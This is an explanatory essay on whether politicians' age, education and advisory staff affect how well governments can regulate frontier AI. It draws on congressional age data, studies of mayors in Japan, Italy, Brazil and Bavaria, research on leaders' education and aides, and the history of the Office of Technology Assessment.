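# Whether political leaders are equipped to govern advanced AI, and what their age and expertise have to do with it

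## What being equipped to govern AI means

Governing artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding what the companies that build AI systems may do and making those companies comply. The decisions fall to the political class, meaning elected politicians, ministers, and the senior advisers who make or block national decisions. During 2026, as some of the companies' own leaders began to ask for restraint, an old complaint about politicians and technology became a more specific worry that the people who must govern advanced AI are too old, too untrained or too slow for the job.

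The journalist Alan Rusbridger argues in Prospect's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026) that politicians are poorly equipped to govern AI. Rusbridger begins with hearings in the US Congress, including one in 2018 where Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook how a free service could make money, and Zuckerberg replied that it runs ads. Rusbridger adds that few British MPs understood the derivatives behind the financial crash of 2008, and that most lawmakers did not really understand the bulk surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The banks and spy agencies at least employed people who did. With AI, even insiders struggle. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers do not understand how their own systems work.

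Rusbridger also asked two chatbots which lawmakers could hold their own against such a company. ChatGPT named one of the 650 MPs, and Claude named four members of Congress. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot's answer depends largely on published credentials. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, also gave a low estimate, telling a conference that perhaps 25 of some 430 House members follow AI policy seriously, according to MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*. He attributed this to members' lack of technical backgrounds.

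Other critics bring in age. Landymore (2026), in *Aging Congress Is Completely Ill-Equipped to Regulate AI*, repeats Representative Sam Liccardo's remark that some colleagues are "still trying to spell AI". The headline is about age but the remark is about knowledge, and the two are easy to conflate. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, also conflate them, though with more evidence, since more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told them they rarely or never use AI.

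### Four things that can come apart

The word "equipped" covers at least four things, and a government can have any one of them while lacking the rest.

Personal expertise is what a politician knows about a subject from training, work or study. For example, Beyer went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning.

Advisory capacity is the staff, agencies and outside experts a politician can consult. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, describes the shortage in Congress, where staff come to Hammond saying their boss wants to do something on AI but has given no other direction. Company briefings then fill the gap. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million together. Advice can therefore be plentiful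 but poor if most of it comes from firms with a stake in the answer. Governments also need state capacity, the ability to carry out what they decide, which requires money, skilled people and working organisations. For example, a minister may get good advice to test every new model but have nobody to run the tests.

Legal authority is the power to demand information, order changes, impose fines or stop a release. A government may lack it by choice. In September 2026, according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), the Speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate action by Congress. Johnson may be wrong, but disagreeing about whether a government should hold a power is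 different from failing to understand the technology.

Response lag is the number of months from a stated triggering event to the first binding rule, and from there to the rule's first enforcement. Suppose a model causes a serious accident in January 2030, a binding rule follows in July 2031, and a regulator imposes the first fine in March 2033. The lag is 18 months to the rule and another 20 to its enforcement. It would be longer if counted from the model's release, so a comparison between governments has to name the event each time. Voluntary promises by companies do not count as binding rules. If no binding rule exists yet, the months counted so far are a minimum.

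The measure also misses whatever happened before the event. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), an article about robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, describes public institutions as slow to "observe, interpret, and respond to" the effects of a technology. Timing a government from a public accident mostly measures how quickly it responds, so a government that had failed to notice the danger for three years beforehand would score no worse.

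An invented case shows how the four can occur separately. In Norland, the technology minister is 38 and has a doctorate in machine learning. The ministry has four people working on AI and no laboratory. It can ask companies for documents, but the law doesn't require them to answer. One spring, a new model helps criminals shut down several hospitals. The minister understands within a day how the attack worked and asks the company for its safety tests, but the company refuses. Parliament takes 20 months to pass a bill. In neighbouring Sudland, the prime minister is 77 and has never used a chatbot. Sudland has an agency with 150 engineers and a statute that lets the prime minister suspend a product. The agency reports on the model within a week, and the prime minister signs the suspension a few days later.

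Sudland is better equipped on this occasion. But its prime minister cannot tell when the agency is wrong, which might matter a great deal next time. If Sudland kept the statute but lost the engineers, it could still suspend products but would have no way of knowing which ones to suspend.

### Frontier AI in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks by itself, so it does not fall under any single ministry. The best models also keep improving, so a rule written around this year's best model may soon describe an ordinary one.

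Governments came under unusual pressure over these models in the autumn of 2026. In September a researcher at Anthropic, Jacob Coxon, resigned and published a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Landymore credits the post with stirring Congress. Amodei argued that companies should pace the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could catch up, and two rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, publicly agreed. In Britain more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

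The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), which reports the British appeal, concludes from these events that companies used to dealing with technology ministries now meet defence establishments, security agencies and heads of government. If that is right, the personal qualities of top leaders matter more than they did when specialists in a ministry handled AI.

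### Why law tends to arrive late

Some older explanations for slow government have nothing to do with who the politicians are. One is the pacing problem, the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology. The legal scholar Gary Marchant gave an influential account of it in a chapter called *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argues that technologies are developing at an accelerating pace while the institutions that oversee them are, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked, regulation has become rigid and courts are slow. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight.

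Andrew Askland's introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) retells one of Marchant's examples. Congress wrote a statute that tied deadlines and duties for cleaner air to a particular ozone standard, but also required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Congress did not say what would happen to the duties once the standard changed, and enforcing them unaltered would then have been absurd. Congress could have foreseen this without understanding the chemistry of ozone. Marchant's remedies also concern legal design. They include laws that expire unless the legislature renews them, compulsory periodic reviews, and rules that state principles instead of detailed prescriptions.

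On this account, a parliament of thirty-year-old engineers would also lag if it worked under the same procedures. But Askland still thinks knowledge matters, because law applies principles to facts, and lawmakers who misread the facts of a technology will pick the wrong principles. They do better to learn about a technology early, before other systems depend on it and make it hard to change.

That last point is close to the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology's effects show only as people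 build it into products, deploy it widely and make it part of social and economic life, and by then many of them have reasons to keep it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) finds this pattern in AI that generates text and images, where many risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

Acting faster would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because a legislature that acts within a month of a new model's release has had only a month to learn about it. A quick response is therefore not always good.

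Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed, though many who cite it leave this out. Genus and Stirling list his proposals, which include keeping several technical options open, managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched, and making experts less dogmatic. All of these depend more on making decisions that people can reverse later than on politicians of any age or education being able to foresee the future.

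### How old the legislators and leaders are

The figures on Congress depend on the date and on the kind of average. Pew Research Center's *Age and generation in the 119th Congress* (2025) gives the median age, the age that splits a chamber into an older and a younger half, at the start of each recent Congress:

| Congress convened | House median age | Senate median age |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 58.4 | 62.4 |
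| 2019 | 58.0 | 63.6 |
| 2021 | 58.9 | 64.8 |
| 2023 | 57.9 | 65.3 |
| 2025 | 57.5 | 64.7 |

The House has grown very slightly younger since 2017 and the Senate about two years older. Members also age in office. By July 2026 the median senator was 66, according to *This Congress is one of the oldest yet* (Bartlett-Imadegawa and Agiesta, 2026). In a CNN poll reported there, 58% of Americans called the share of elderly lawmakers a major problem.

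The change since 1981 is larger. That year, the median age of members of Congress was at its lowest since at least 1951, and about 37% of members were under 45. In 2025 the share was 16%, according to Monte Caseros Total's *El problema de la edad*, which also counts 20 members aged 80 or over at the start of that year. By June 2026 there were 24, according to the Brennan Center's *Age Limits Would Strengthen Congress* (2026), which ranks this Congress as the third oldest in US history. The number of voting members aged 80 or over may be 23, because the NBC News count of 24 in January seems to include the non-voting delegate for Washington, D.C., as Nitzberg (2026) notes in *Congress has two dozen lawmakers 80 or older*.

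The November 2026 elections will lower the mean age of senators to 63 in January, according to CBS News' *Meet the 19 new senators set to be sworn in*. It was 63.9 when the outgoing Congress began, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress*.

Legislatures elsewhere are younger. *Youth participation in national parliaments* (Joshi, 2026), a survey of 155 countries for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, found that 19.0% of the world's parliamentarians were aged 40 or under in July 2025, up from 12.9% in 2014. Almost all of that gain came before 2023. The share is 21.4% in lower and single chambers and 6.3% in upper chambers. East Asia has the lowest share of any subregion, at 7.2%.

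Of the leaders whose decisions most affect AI, Donald Trump turned 80 in June 2026, Xi Jinping is 73, Narendra Modi is 76, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, is 68. Burnham is 56, a little younger than the median member of the US House. The New Daily's *Ageing of power and the youthification of politics* (2026) compares national leaders across major economies since 1901 and finds that today's are the oldest in that time. It attributes this to the size of the baby-boom generation, longer lives and the advantages of incumbency.

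### The two claims

The worry contains two testable claims. The first is that older leaders respond worse to advanced AI than younger leaders would in the same post. The second is that leaders without technical knowledge respond worse than leaders who have it. A worse response can be a later one, which response lag measures, or one whose rules miss the danger or can't be enforced.

The claims need separate tests because age and knowledge do not always go together. Beyer, who has the machine-learning degree, is 76, while Johnson, who said in late 2025 that he did not think he had ever used AI, is 54. The long record of old legislatures does not settle the first claim either. The political scientist James Curry says in Roll Call's *Congress' wide age gap comes into focus* (2026) that a link between the age of Congress and its effectiveness is hard to prove, and that some of the more productive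 recent Congresses were among the oldest. Productivity here presumably means passing laws, and a Congress could pass many laws and still be late on AI.

Comparing the five leaders adds little. Trump and Xi are seven years apart in age, but their political systems also differ in nearly every way. A fair test of the first claim needs places that are very similar except in their politicians' ages.

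## Do older politicians make different policy?

Town governments come close to that test, because hundreds of municipalities elect leaders of very different ages under the same rules. Economists and political scientists have studied them in Japan, Italy, Brazil and the German state of Bavaria. A smaller body of research covers national leaders and members of the US Congress. Age might matter for several reasons, and they predict different behaviour.

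### Why age might matter

One possible reason older politicians might make different policy is declining health and mental sharpness. If that is the main reason, older leaders should work more slowly and master less detail on every subject, throughout their terms. The gap should also widen late in life, so a mayor of 60 should differ little from a mayor of 45, while a president of 82 might differ a great deal from one of 65.

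Differences in familiarity with new technology would affect a narrower range of policy. A leader who rarely uses AI might misjudge it and still make excellent policy on pensions or roads. These differences can also shrink, since a 75-year-old can learn to use a new tool.

A person's time horizon is how far ahead they have reason to care. A politician of 40 can expect to live with the results of a decision for decades. Younger politicians should therefore be more willing than older ones to accept sacrifices now for benefits that arrive much later.

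Career incentives push in the opposite direction. A young mayor has more elections ahead and more offices to seek than one near retirement, and so gains more from pleasing voters quickly. Younger politicians should therefore be more likely to time popular measures just before elections. *Old and Young Politicians*, a 2019 study of Italian mayors by Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano, traces concern about young politicians' ambition to a Roman law of 180 BC that set minimum ages for magistrates. Rome passed the law shortly after Scipio Africanus became consul at 30, and the established elite thought that ambition drove young leaders too much.

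The remaining explanation is when a person went to school. Someone who learned about climate change at 12 may govern differently from someone who first read about it at 50, and this difference should last as both grow older.

The first four explanations mostly describe ageing effects, which are differences caused by growing older. The last describes a cohort effect, a difference caused by having been born and schooled in a certain period. Familiarity with technology can be either. If ageing makes leaders worse at governing AI, a maximum age for office would help in every generation. If the cause is a cohort effect, the problem fades as one generation replaces another, though the next generation may be just as unfamiliar with a newer technology.

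Researchers cannot separate the effects of age from those of birth cohort by looking at a single year, because everyone who is 70 in 2026 was born at about the same time. Today's frontier AI models are only a few years old, so no sitting head of government learned about them at school. A cohort effect on AI policy would have to come from something more general, such as having grown up with computers.

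### How close elections work as an experiment

In Japan, towns with younger mayors tend to be bigger and more urban, with younger populations, so they might spend more on children whoever was in charge. To account for these differences, McClean (2023), in *Does the Underrepresentation of Young People in Political Institutions Matter*, used a close-election study, which compares towns where a younger candidate barely won with towns where one barely lost.

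McClean began with 12,191 candidates in 6,371 mayoral elections between 2006 and 2019, and kept the races in which one of the top two candidates was under 50 and the other was 50 or older. The average age gap between the rivals was 19.4 years. For each race, McClean recorded the younger candidate's margin in percentage points, as a positive number for a win and a negative number for a loss.

McClean then calculated how much each town's spending on child welfare, per child under 15, changed between the year before the election and the year after it. He counted only discretionary spending, the part the mayor can change in the annual budget.

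The last step was to plot the change in spending against the margin, fit one line through the towns where the younger candidate lost and another through the towns where they won, and measure the gap between the lines at a margin of zero. Near zero, a few hundred votes or bad weather could have decided the race, so the towns on either side should be alike except for who became mayor. The gap therefore estimates the effect of electing the younger candidate.

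The gap in the logarithm of spending was 0.36, which McClean interprets as a rise of about 36%, or roughly $192 more per child in the average town. The exact conversion is 43%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.06 to 0.74. In an earlier version of the paper, McClean (2021) obtained the same figure from 305 elections with margins under 7.8 points, out of the original 6,371.

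In McClean's checks, the towns on either side of zero had similar populations, age profiles and welfare spending before the election. Electing a younger mayor also made no difference to mandatory spending, which the central government largely sets by formula. A jump there would have meant that something other than the mayor was affecting spending.

McClean notes in a footnote that comparing close elections identifies the effect of electing a younger mayor, but cannot isolate age from the mayor's other characteristics. Mayors under 50, for example, had spent less time as mayor. McClean therefore looked at challengers who beat incumbents. Those under 50 raised child spending and those 50 or over did not, so inexperience alone probably does not explain the result.

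The estimate also applies only to towns with close races. When McClean ran an ordinary regression on all 6,371 elections, mayors under 50 raised child welfare spending by a little over 7%. That method is worse at ruling out other causes, but it suggests that 36% is too high for the typical town. The close-race comparison cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of birth cohort, because younger winners were also born later.

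### Japan: more nurseries, and no less for the old

Younger mayors in Japan roughly doubled long-term investment in child welfare, mostly to build and enlarge childcare centres, and cut short-term child welfare subsidies by about 23%. Their estimated effect on elderly welfare spending was close to zero. They found the extra money elsewhere in the budget and by issuing municipal bonds.

McClean tested three explanations. Mayors under 50 who were raising children increased child spending by 55%, compared with 22% for those without children, which suggests that stage of life matters. The move from subsidies to buildings is consistent with a longer time horizon. Competition for young voters did not explain the result, since the effect was no stronger in towns with younger electorates. In interviews, an older mayor admitted not understanding "why young people are complaining about a lack of child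 care support", given how much more generous benefits had become.

The 2021 version also compares mayors aged 70 or over with younger mayors. The older mayors raised short-term spending on the elderly by 19% without changing total spending on the elderly or on children. This is the only test in the four town studies that compares politicians of that age with younger ones.

### Italy: young mayors spend before elections

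The Italian results are less flattering to young politicians. Alesina and colleagues used data on nearly 23,000 mayoral terms that began between 1998 and 2013. Among mayors who could still run again, the younger ones raised capital spending (roads, buildings and other lasting assets) by €7 to €8 per resident in the year before an election, about a tenth of the annual average. Older mayors raised it by about €1 at most. Among those who had won close races, younger mayors raised it by €9 to €10 and older mayors by about zero.

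A mayor's age made no difference to average revenue or spending over a whole term. House prices did not respond either, though they should rise if a mayor governs noticeably better. Age also had no effect on speed, measured as the share of promised spending on public services that the town delivered. The estimate implies that a mayor 30 years older would deliver about a tenth of a percentage point less of what was promised, against an average of 77%.

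Alesina, Troiano and Cassidy credit career incentives because of the timing. In an earlier working paper (2015), they reasoned that if younger mayors were simply more energetic, they would win extra money from higher levels of government every year, but they did so only before elections. A longer time horizon would also lead mayors to invest throughout a term, not just before elections. Younger mayors also had more to gain from another term. Each additional year of age lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by about 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 35%, and older mayors moved up to provincial office less often. The evidence linking pre-election spending to re-election is weaker, because the two went together after close races but not reliably enough to rule out chance.

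Alesina and colleagues also changed their method between the two versions. The working paper included a standard close-election analysis, but by 2019 they had decided it was unsuitable because young and old winners of very close races differed in too many other ways. Among those who won by two points or less, 56% of the younger mayors had a university degree, compared with 43% of the older ones. The older winners had about a year more experience in elected city office and were more often born in the town. The published study instead compares each town with itself under mayors of different ages, adjusts for the mayors' other traits, and then repeats the analysis for terms that followed close races. Such differences between young and old winners are a fairly serious objection to every close-election study of age.

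### Brazil: young mayors and the forest

*Young Politicians and Long-Term Policy* (Dahis, de las Heras and Saavedra, 2023) compares deforestation in Amazon municipalities where a young candidate for mayor narrowly won with deforestation in those where one narrowly lost, in elections from 2004 to 2016. Satellites record deforestation, so the data don't rely on a mayor's own figures. Candidates counted as young if they were among the youngest fifth in the country that year, which meant about 35 or under. The sample is small, with 79 narrow wins and 90 narrow losses.

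Towns where the young candidate won lost 0.56 percentage points less of their forest each year, a 74% reduction from the comparison group's average loss of 0.76%. Local GDP did not change significantly, although agriculture's share of it shrank. Young mayors also gave education a larger share of the budget. The deforestation result survived most checks, but it weakened to a reduction of about 50% and lost statistical significance in the check that weighted all races in the sample equally instead of giving more weight to the closest. The estimated drop in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP is more than twice the comparison group's average, which is hard to take literally.

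Deforestation did not differ significantly between mayors older than about 55 and younger ones, so the study found no evidence that old mayors had the opposite effect of young ones.

Dahis and colleagues attribute young mayors' lower deforestation to a cohort effect. If a longer life ahead were the cause, a 50-year-old who beat a 60-year-old should reduce deforestation about as much as a 30-year-old who beat a 40-year-old. But when they compared younger and older winners across all close races, the effect vanished, with an estimate of 0.03 points. It appeared only for mayors in the youngest group, even when the rival was less than ten years older. They also found that a university degree was associated with less deforestation among older mayors but made no clear difference among young ones. They suggest that schools had by then begun to teach about the environment, so young mayors no longer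 needed university to learn about it.

This is suggestive, but the same pattern would appear if people's early thirties were a distinct stage of life. Neither test follows the same people as they grow older, and the study did not measure what any mayor had learned at school. The birth years that count as young also shift over time, so a mayor who was 34 in 2004 counted as young then but not in 2016, at 46, even though a cohort effect would have stayed with that person. The paper's interpretation is inconsistent, since its conclusion says the results support the importance of young mayors' longer time horizon.

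### Bavaria: one vote among sixteen

Unlike mayors, who can often act alone, councillors have to persuade colleagues. In *Young versus Old Politicians in Local Politics*, Baskaran, Hessami and Schirner (2024) asked whether young politicians still influence policy when they are a minority on the council. Bavarian voters can vote for individual candidates on a party's list, and the party's seats go to those with the most personal votes. A few votes often decide who gets the last seats.

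The study treated these seats as a lottery. Suppose two young candidates (40 or under) and two older ones are almost tied for a party's last two seats. On average, one young candidate should get in. If both do, the council has one more young member than expected, which in a council of six puts the share of young members about 17 percentage points above the expected share. The study added up these differences across parties and used them to estimate what young councillors change. It had usable data for 1,145 council elections in 355 municipalities.

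A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of young councillors, about 1.6 people in a typical council of 16, raised the share of the budget going to social spending by 0.7 points, from an average of 8.5%. The increase went to childcare. Towns also added about 1.5 childcare places per 1,000 residents, to an average of 43, but did not hire more childcare staff. Almost every other category of spending stayed the same.

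Some checks weaken the result, which is not statistically significant when spending is measured in euros per resident and fades when only the closest races are included. The researchers suggest that it fades partly because the remaining towns are larger, and young councillors have less influence in large councils.

The young councillors' effect was no larger where they had more votes. It was significant in small councils, in councils with few parties, in those with few women, and under mayors over 40, but not in the opposite cases. The paper infers that young councillors get their way mostly by bargaining and by putting a subject on the agenda that others would not have raised.

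### Wars and bills

Few countries change leaders often enough to study in this way, and the research on national leaders conflicts. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that older leaders were generally more likely to start militarised disputes and to escalate them. In personalist regimes, where power rests with one ruler, the risk fell with age.

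Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, applied the close-election method to national leaders and found that when an older candidate barely defeated a younger one, the country was much less likely to engage in military conflict afterwards. This fits research they cite showing that aggression tends to decline through adulthood, particularly in men.

The two results conflict even for democracies, where Horowitz and colleagues also found that risk rose with a leader's age. The later study deserves more weight for democracies, because a country that expects trouble may prefer an experienced leader, and a comparison across countries could then make the leader's age look like the cause of the trouble. The later study does not cover autocracies, which do not hold close elections of this kind.

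In the US Congress, members' age has more influence on issues that get little public attention. In *An older Congress tends to support more policies that benefit older Americans*, Haydon and Curry identified 463 bills of particular importance to older people among more than 13,000 from 2005 to 2008. They divided these bills by how much attention the subject got in the New York Times. On prominent subjects such as Medicare, the number and influence of older people in a member's district mattered most. On obscure ones, such as elder abuse or the regulation of nursing homes, the member's own age had more influence. They give the example of Orrin Hatch, the senator who asked Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. In his eighties, Hatch led on medical marijuana research while staying conservative on other drug issues.

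By that reasoning, a legislator's age would have influenced AI policy most when AI was obscure, and should matter less now that AI is prominent.

### From town halls to heads of government

None of these studies measures how a politician's age affects AI policy or the regulation of any other new technology, and none measures politicians' health or memory. Applying them to the claim that older leaders respond worse to advanced AI therefore means arguing by analogy.

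The analogy between local policy and AI policy is strongest for time horizon. Rules that slow the release of a risky model sacrifice sales or part of a country's lead over a rival now for a safer future. Building nurseries and protecting forests also mean giving something up now for later benefits, and younger mayors did more of both. But a mayor can see the need for nurseries from a waiting list, whereas leaders disagree about whether the worst dangers of AI are real. Caring about the long term does not settle that disagreement, and a leader who does could still want fewer rules because they expect AI to cure diseases.

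Career incentives might cancel some of the benefit. If young leaders behave like young Italian mayors, they will favour whatever looks good before the next election, which could be an AI safety law or a new data centre. If advanced AI mainly requires caution in a confrontation between states, the work of Bertoli and colleagues counts in favour of older leaders.

The ages in these studies are also a poor match for the people at issue.

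| Study | Who counts as young | Typical gap between young and old |
|---|---|---|
| McClean, Japan | Under 50 | 19 years |
| Alesina and colleagues, Italy | The younger of the top two candidates, about 43 on average | 12 years |
| Dahis and colleagues, Brazil | About 35 or under | 18 years |
| Baskaran and colleagues, Bavaria | 40 or under | 20 years |

Most of the comparisons are between people in their thirties or forties and people in their fifties or sixties. Several of the leaders who matter most for AI are in their seventies or older, when mental decline would be most likely to show. McClean's test of mayors over 70 comes closest to covering that age group, but it measured what the mayors spent money on, not how well they understood that spending.

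The Italian measure of delivery is the closest one here to how quickly leaders respond, and it shows no difference by age. That is some evidence against the idea that older leaders are slower in general. But the measure covers routine services that the town had already budgeted for, and reacting to an unfamiliar danger is a different task.

Heads of government also have far larger staffs than mayors, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of their age. In a later version of the Brazilian paper, Dahis and colleagues report that young mayors hired more young bureaucrats. Some of the apparent effect of a mayor's age may therefore come from these hires, and an older leader could have hired the same people.

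## Must the expertise belong to the leader?

If an older mayor can hire young officials, a leader who knows little about AI can perhaps hire people who know a lot. Whether that is enough depends on how much a leader's own education matters and how much advisers shape the leader's decisions. Researchers have studied both, though not for AI.

### Do educated leaders govern better?

Comparing economic growth under more and less educated leaders proves little, because countries may pick different kinds of leader in good times and bad. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken partly avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office, because the timing of a heart attack, for example, doesn't depend on the economy. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, they found 77 leaders who had died in office other than by assassination and dropped 20 for lack of economic data.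 They then compared growth in the three to seven years before and after each of the other 57 deaths. Growth changed far more than it normally does, so leaders seem to matter.

*Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) extended the method to education, using data on more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004 and a wider set of departures through natural death or terminal illness. Growth fell by an average of 0.713 percentage points when a leader with a postgraduate qualification left office in this way, and by 0.05 points when the leader had no such qualification. A blog post with the same title, *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011), quotes these figures but advises against putting much faith in them, because comparisons across countries also produce absurd correlations.

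The political scientists Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu revisited the question in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016). They compared politicians with and without college degrees, including national leaders, members of the US Congress, and Brazilian mayors whose towns the federal government had picked by lottery for an audit. They found no evidence that graduates did better on economic performance, re-election or corruption.

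Carnes and Lupu count a leader with only a bachelor's degree as educated, but the growth figures from Besley and colleagues put that leader in the less educated group, so both results could be right if only advanced degrees matter. A leader's death also makes only the timing of the departure random. Leaders with doctorates may still differ from other leaders in family background or party, and the result from Besley and colleagues could reflect those differences.

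The disagreement may also be partly noise. Easterly and Pennings, economists at New York University and the World Bank, estimated the effect of individual national leaders on economic growth and found few whose effect they could distinguish from chance. Many of those few were unexpected. If a single leader's effect is so hard to detect, an average over a modest number of deaths can easily change with the definition of "educated".

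Close elections provide stronger evidence, though for a much lower office. In *Do Educated Leaders Affect Economic Development?*, Jain, Kashyap and colleagues (2022) studied narrow races between graduates and non-graduates for seats in India's state assemblies. Reliable local growth figures don't exist, so they used satellite measurements of how bright each constituency was at night from 2009 to 2013. Electing a graduate raised the yearly growth in brightness by about 3 percentage points, which they convert into 0.3 to 0.45 points of GDP growth. Access to roads and electricity improved, and the gain was larger in the poorest states. Finishing school without getting a degree made no difference.

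That effect is real, but other traits had larger effects on the same measure. Earlier Indian studies found that electing a woman raised growth in brightness by about 15 points, and electing a politician accused of a crime lowered it by about 24. Results for other outcomes are mixed even within India. *Do educated politicians facilitate better public health?* (Anil and Sahoo, 2025) found that fewer infants and young children died in places that elected graduates, while an earlier study that shared an author found no effect on pupils' education across the country.

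Some Indian states have made schooling a condition of standing for local office. In Haryana the rule disqualified more than half of all women and 68% of Dalit women, who belong to the groups at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Requiring candidates to pass a test on AI would likewise exclude people for reasons unrelated to how well they would govern.

A degree is a poor measure of what someone knows about a particular technology, since the postgraduate leaders in the study by Besley and colleagues include lawyers. Li, Xi and Yao (2018) come closer in *Leaders' Education and Economic Liberalization* by looking at what leaders studied. Using data on more than 140 countries, they found that educated leaders were more likely to open up their economies, and that the effect was strongest for those who had studied economics or natural science. But they treat education as a source of ideas, so their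 result shows that scientists in office prefer certain policies, not that they understand technical problems better.

### The aides who write the bills

Tom Harkin, a former Democratic senator from Iowa, often joked that "senators were a constitutional impediment to the smooth functioning of staff", according to Good Authority, a politics website. Each member of the US House may employ up to 18 full-time aides, who typically write the bills. Because the aides' names don't appear on the bills, it is hard to tell whether a productive office has a good member or good aides.

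Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, separated the two by following aides who changed jobs. House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 gave them roughly 15,000 aides, of whom about 2,800 moved between offices. Their basic model treats the number of bills an office produces in a quarter as a sum:

bills = the member's contribution + the contributions of all the aides in the office + an effect of that quarter + chance

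Suppose an aide leaves an office that writes 12 bills a quarter for one that writes 18. If the old office falls to 10 and the new one rises to 20, the aide probably contributes about two bills a quarter. Real offices gain and lose several aides at once, so the model estimates each person's contribution from all the moves together. Kao and Ji then calculated how much of the gap between the more productive half of offices and the less productive half came from aides.

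They put the aides' share at about 40%, with one method giving 37% and another 49%. The share was only 20% to 25% for bills that got out of committee or passed the House, where committee staff and party leaders have more say, but about 40% for bills that became law. An office's output changed in the same quarter that an aide arrived and showed no trend beforehand. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that good aides join offices that are already improving.

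Counting bills is a crude way to measure influence, since an office can write 20 trivial ones. However, the share was also about 40% on a score that gives important bills more weight. Most aides had almost no effect on the count, as many of them answer letters or deal with the press. A small minority accounted for most of the aides' contribution.

Aides also influenced the content of bills, though only on some subjects. Members accounted for most of the left-right differences between offices, but aides accounted for about 80% of the ideological differences on issues that don't fit the usual left-right divide. AI may still be one of those issues, since Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a joint draft framework for frontier models in June 2026. If so, an aide's views on AI could matter more than their views on tax.

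The member still matters even with good aides. Kao and Ji also fitted a model in which contributions can multiply as well as add up. They found that one aide could replace another fairly easily, but aides could not easily replace a capable member, and the best aides achieved more under effective members. A government therefore can't fully make up for a weak leader by hiring strong staff, although "effective" here means producing bills and does not measure technical knowledge.

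Attempts to apply this method to technology have not worked so far. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran bills and the Congressional Record through software that detects AI-written text, and at first reported that aides carried the habit of using AI from office to office. Decker withdrew the finding after fixing a statistical error.

Leaders who rely on aides for expertise can lose it when those aides leave. Kao and Ji put congressional aides' average pay at just under $45,000 a year and their average stay in Congress at a little over two years, and many go on to become lobbyists. An aide's effect on an office disappeared in the quarter the aide left. Aides who know AI are especially hard to keep because so many employers want them, so a congressional office that trains an aide in AI also makes that aide easier to hire away.

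### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to employ a permanent staff for this kind of work. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, and the office opened in 1974. Its governing board had 12 legislators, with equal numbers from each chamber and each party. Over its 23-year history, OTA produced some 750 reports, according to Transformer. By the end, it cost $22 million a year.

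One of these reports dealt with old buildings and archaeological sites. In the 1980s the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs asked OTA to study which technologies could help preserve them, and how well federal agencies were using those technologies to carry out preservation laws. For its full assessments, OTA usually worked with a panel of outside specialists and interested groups, who commented on drafts but did not have to endorse the result. It normally set out options for Congress and left the choice to the members.

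*Technologies for Prehistoric and Historic Preservation*, which OTA published in September 1986, found among other things that people needed more training in using these technologies. Congress later set up a national centre for preservation technology and training, which opened in 1994 at a university in Louisiana and went on to award more than $9 million in research grants. Good advice took eight years to lead to a working organisation, even though no powerful industry opposed it.

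Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections and closed OTA the following year. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the time, gives the official reasons. Republican leaders wanted to cut spending, and the Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' research questions, could probably take over many of OTA's duties. The essay adds that people had voiced similar doubts before OTA existed. Another common complaint was that full assessments could arrive after Congress had dealt with the matter.

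Politics also contributed to the closure. House Republicans called the office wasteful and hostile to their party, and some conservatives had resented its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's plans for missile defence. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, goes further and calls the closure a blow for "ignorance, bias, and deference to private industry". Moran writes for a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, and many members probably did want to save money. But $22 million was a tiny part of the federal budget, so cost alone is an unconvincing explanation. OTA's board was split evenly between the parties, but that did not protect the office once one party had decided it was an opponent. A new office that judged AI models would face the same risk as soon as it contradicted a president's AI policy.

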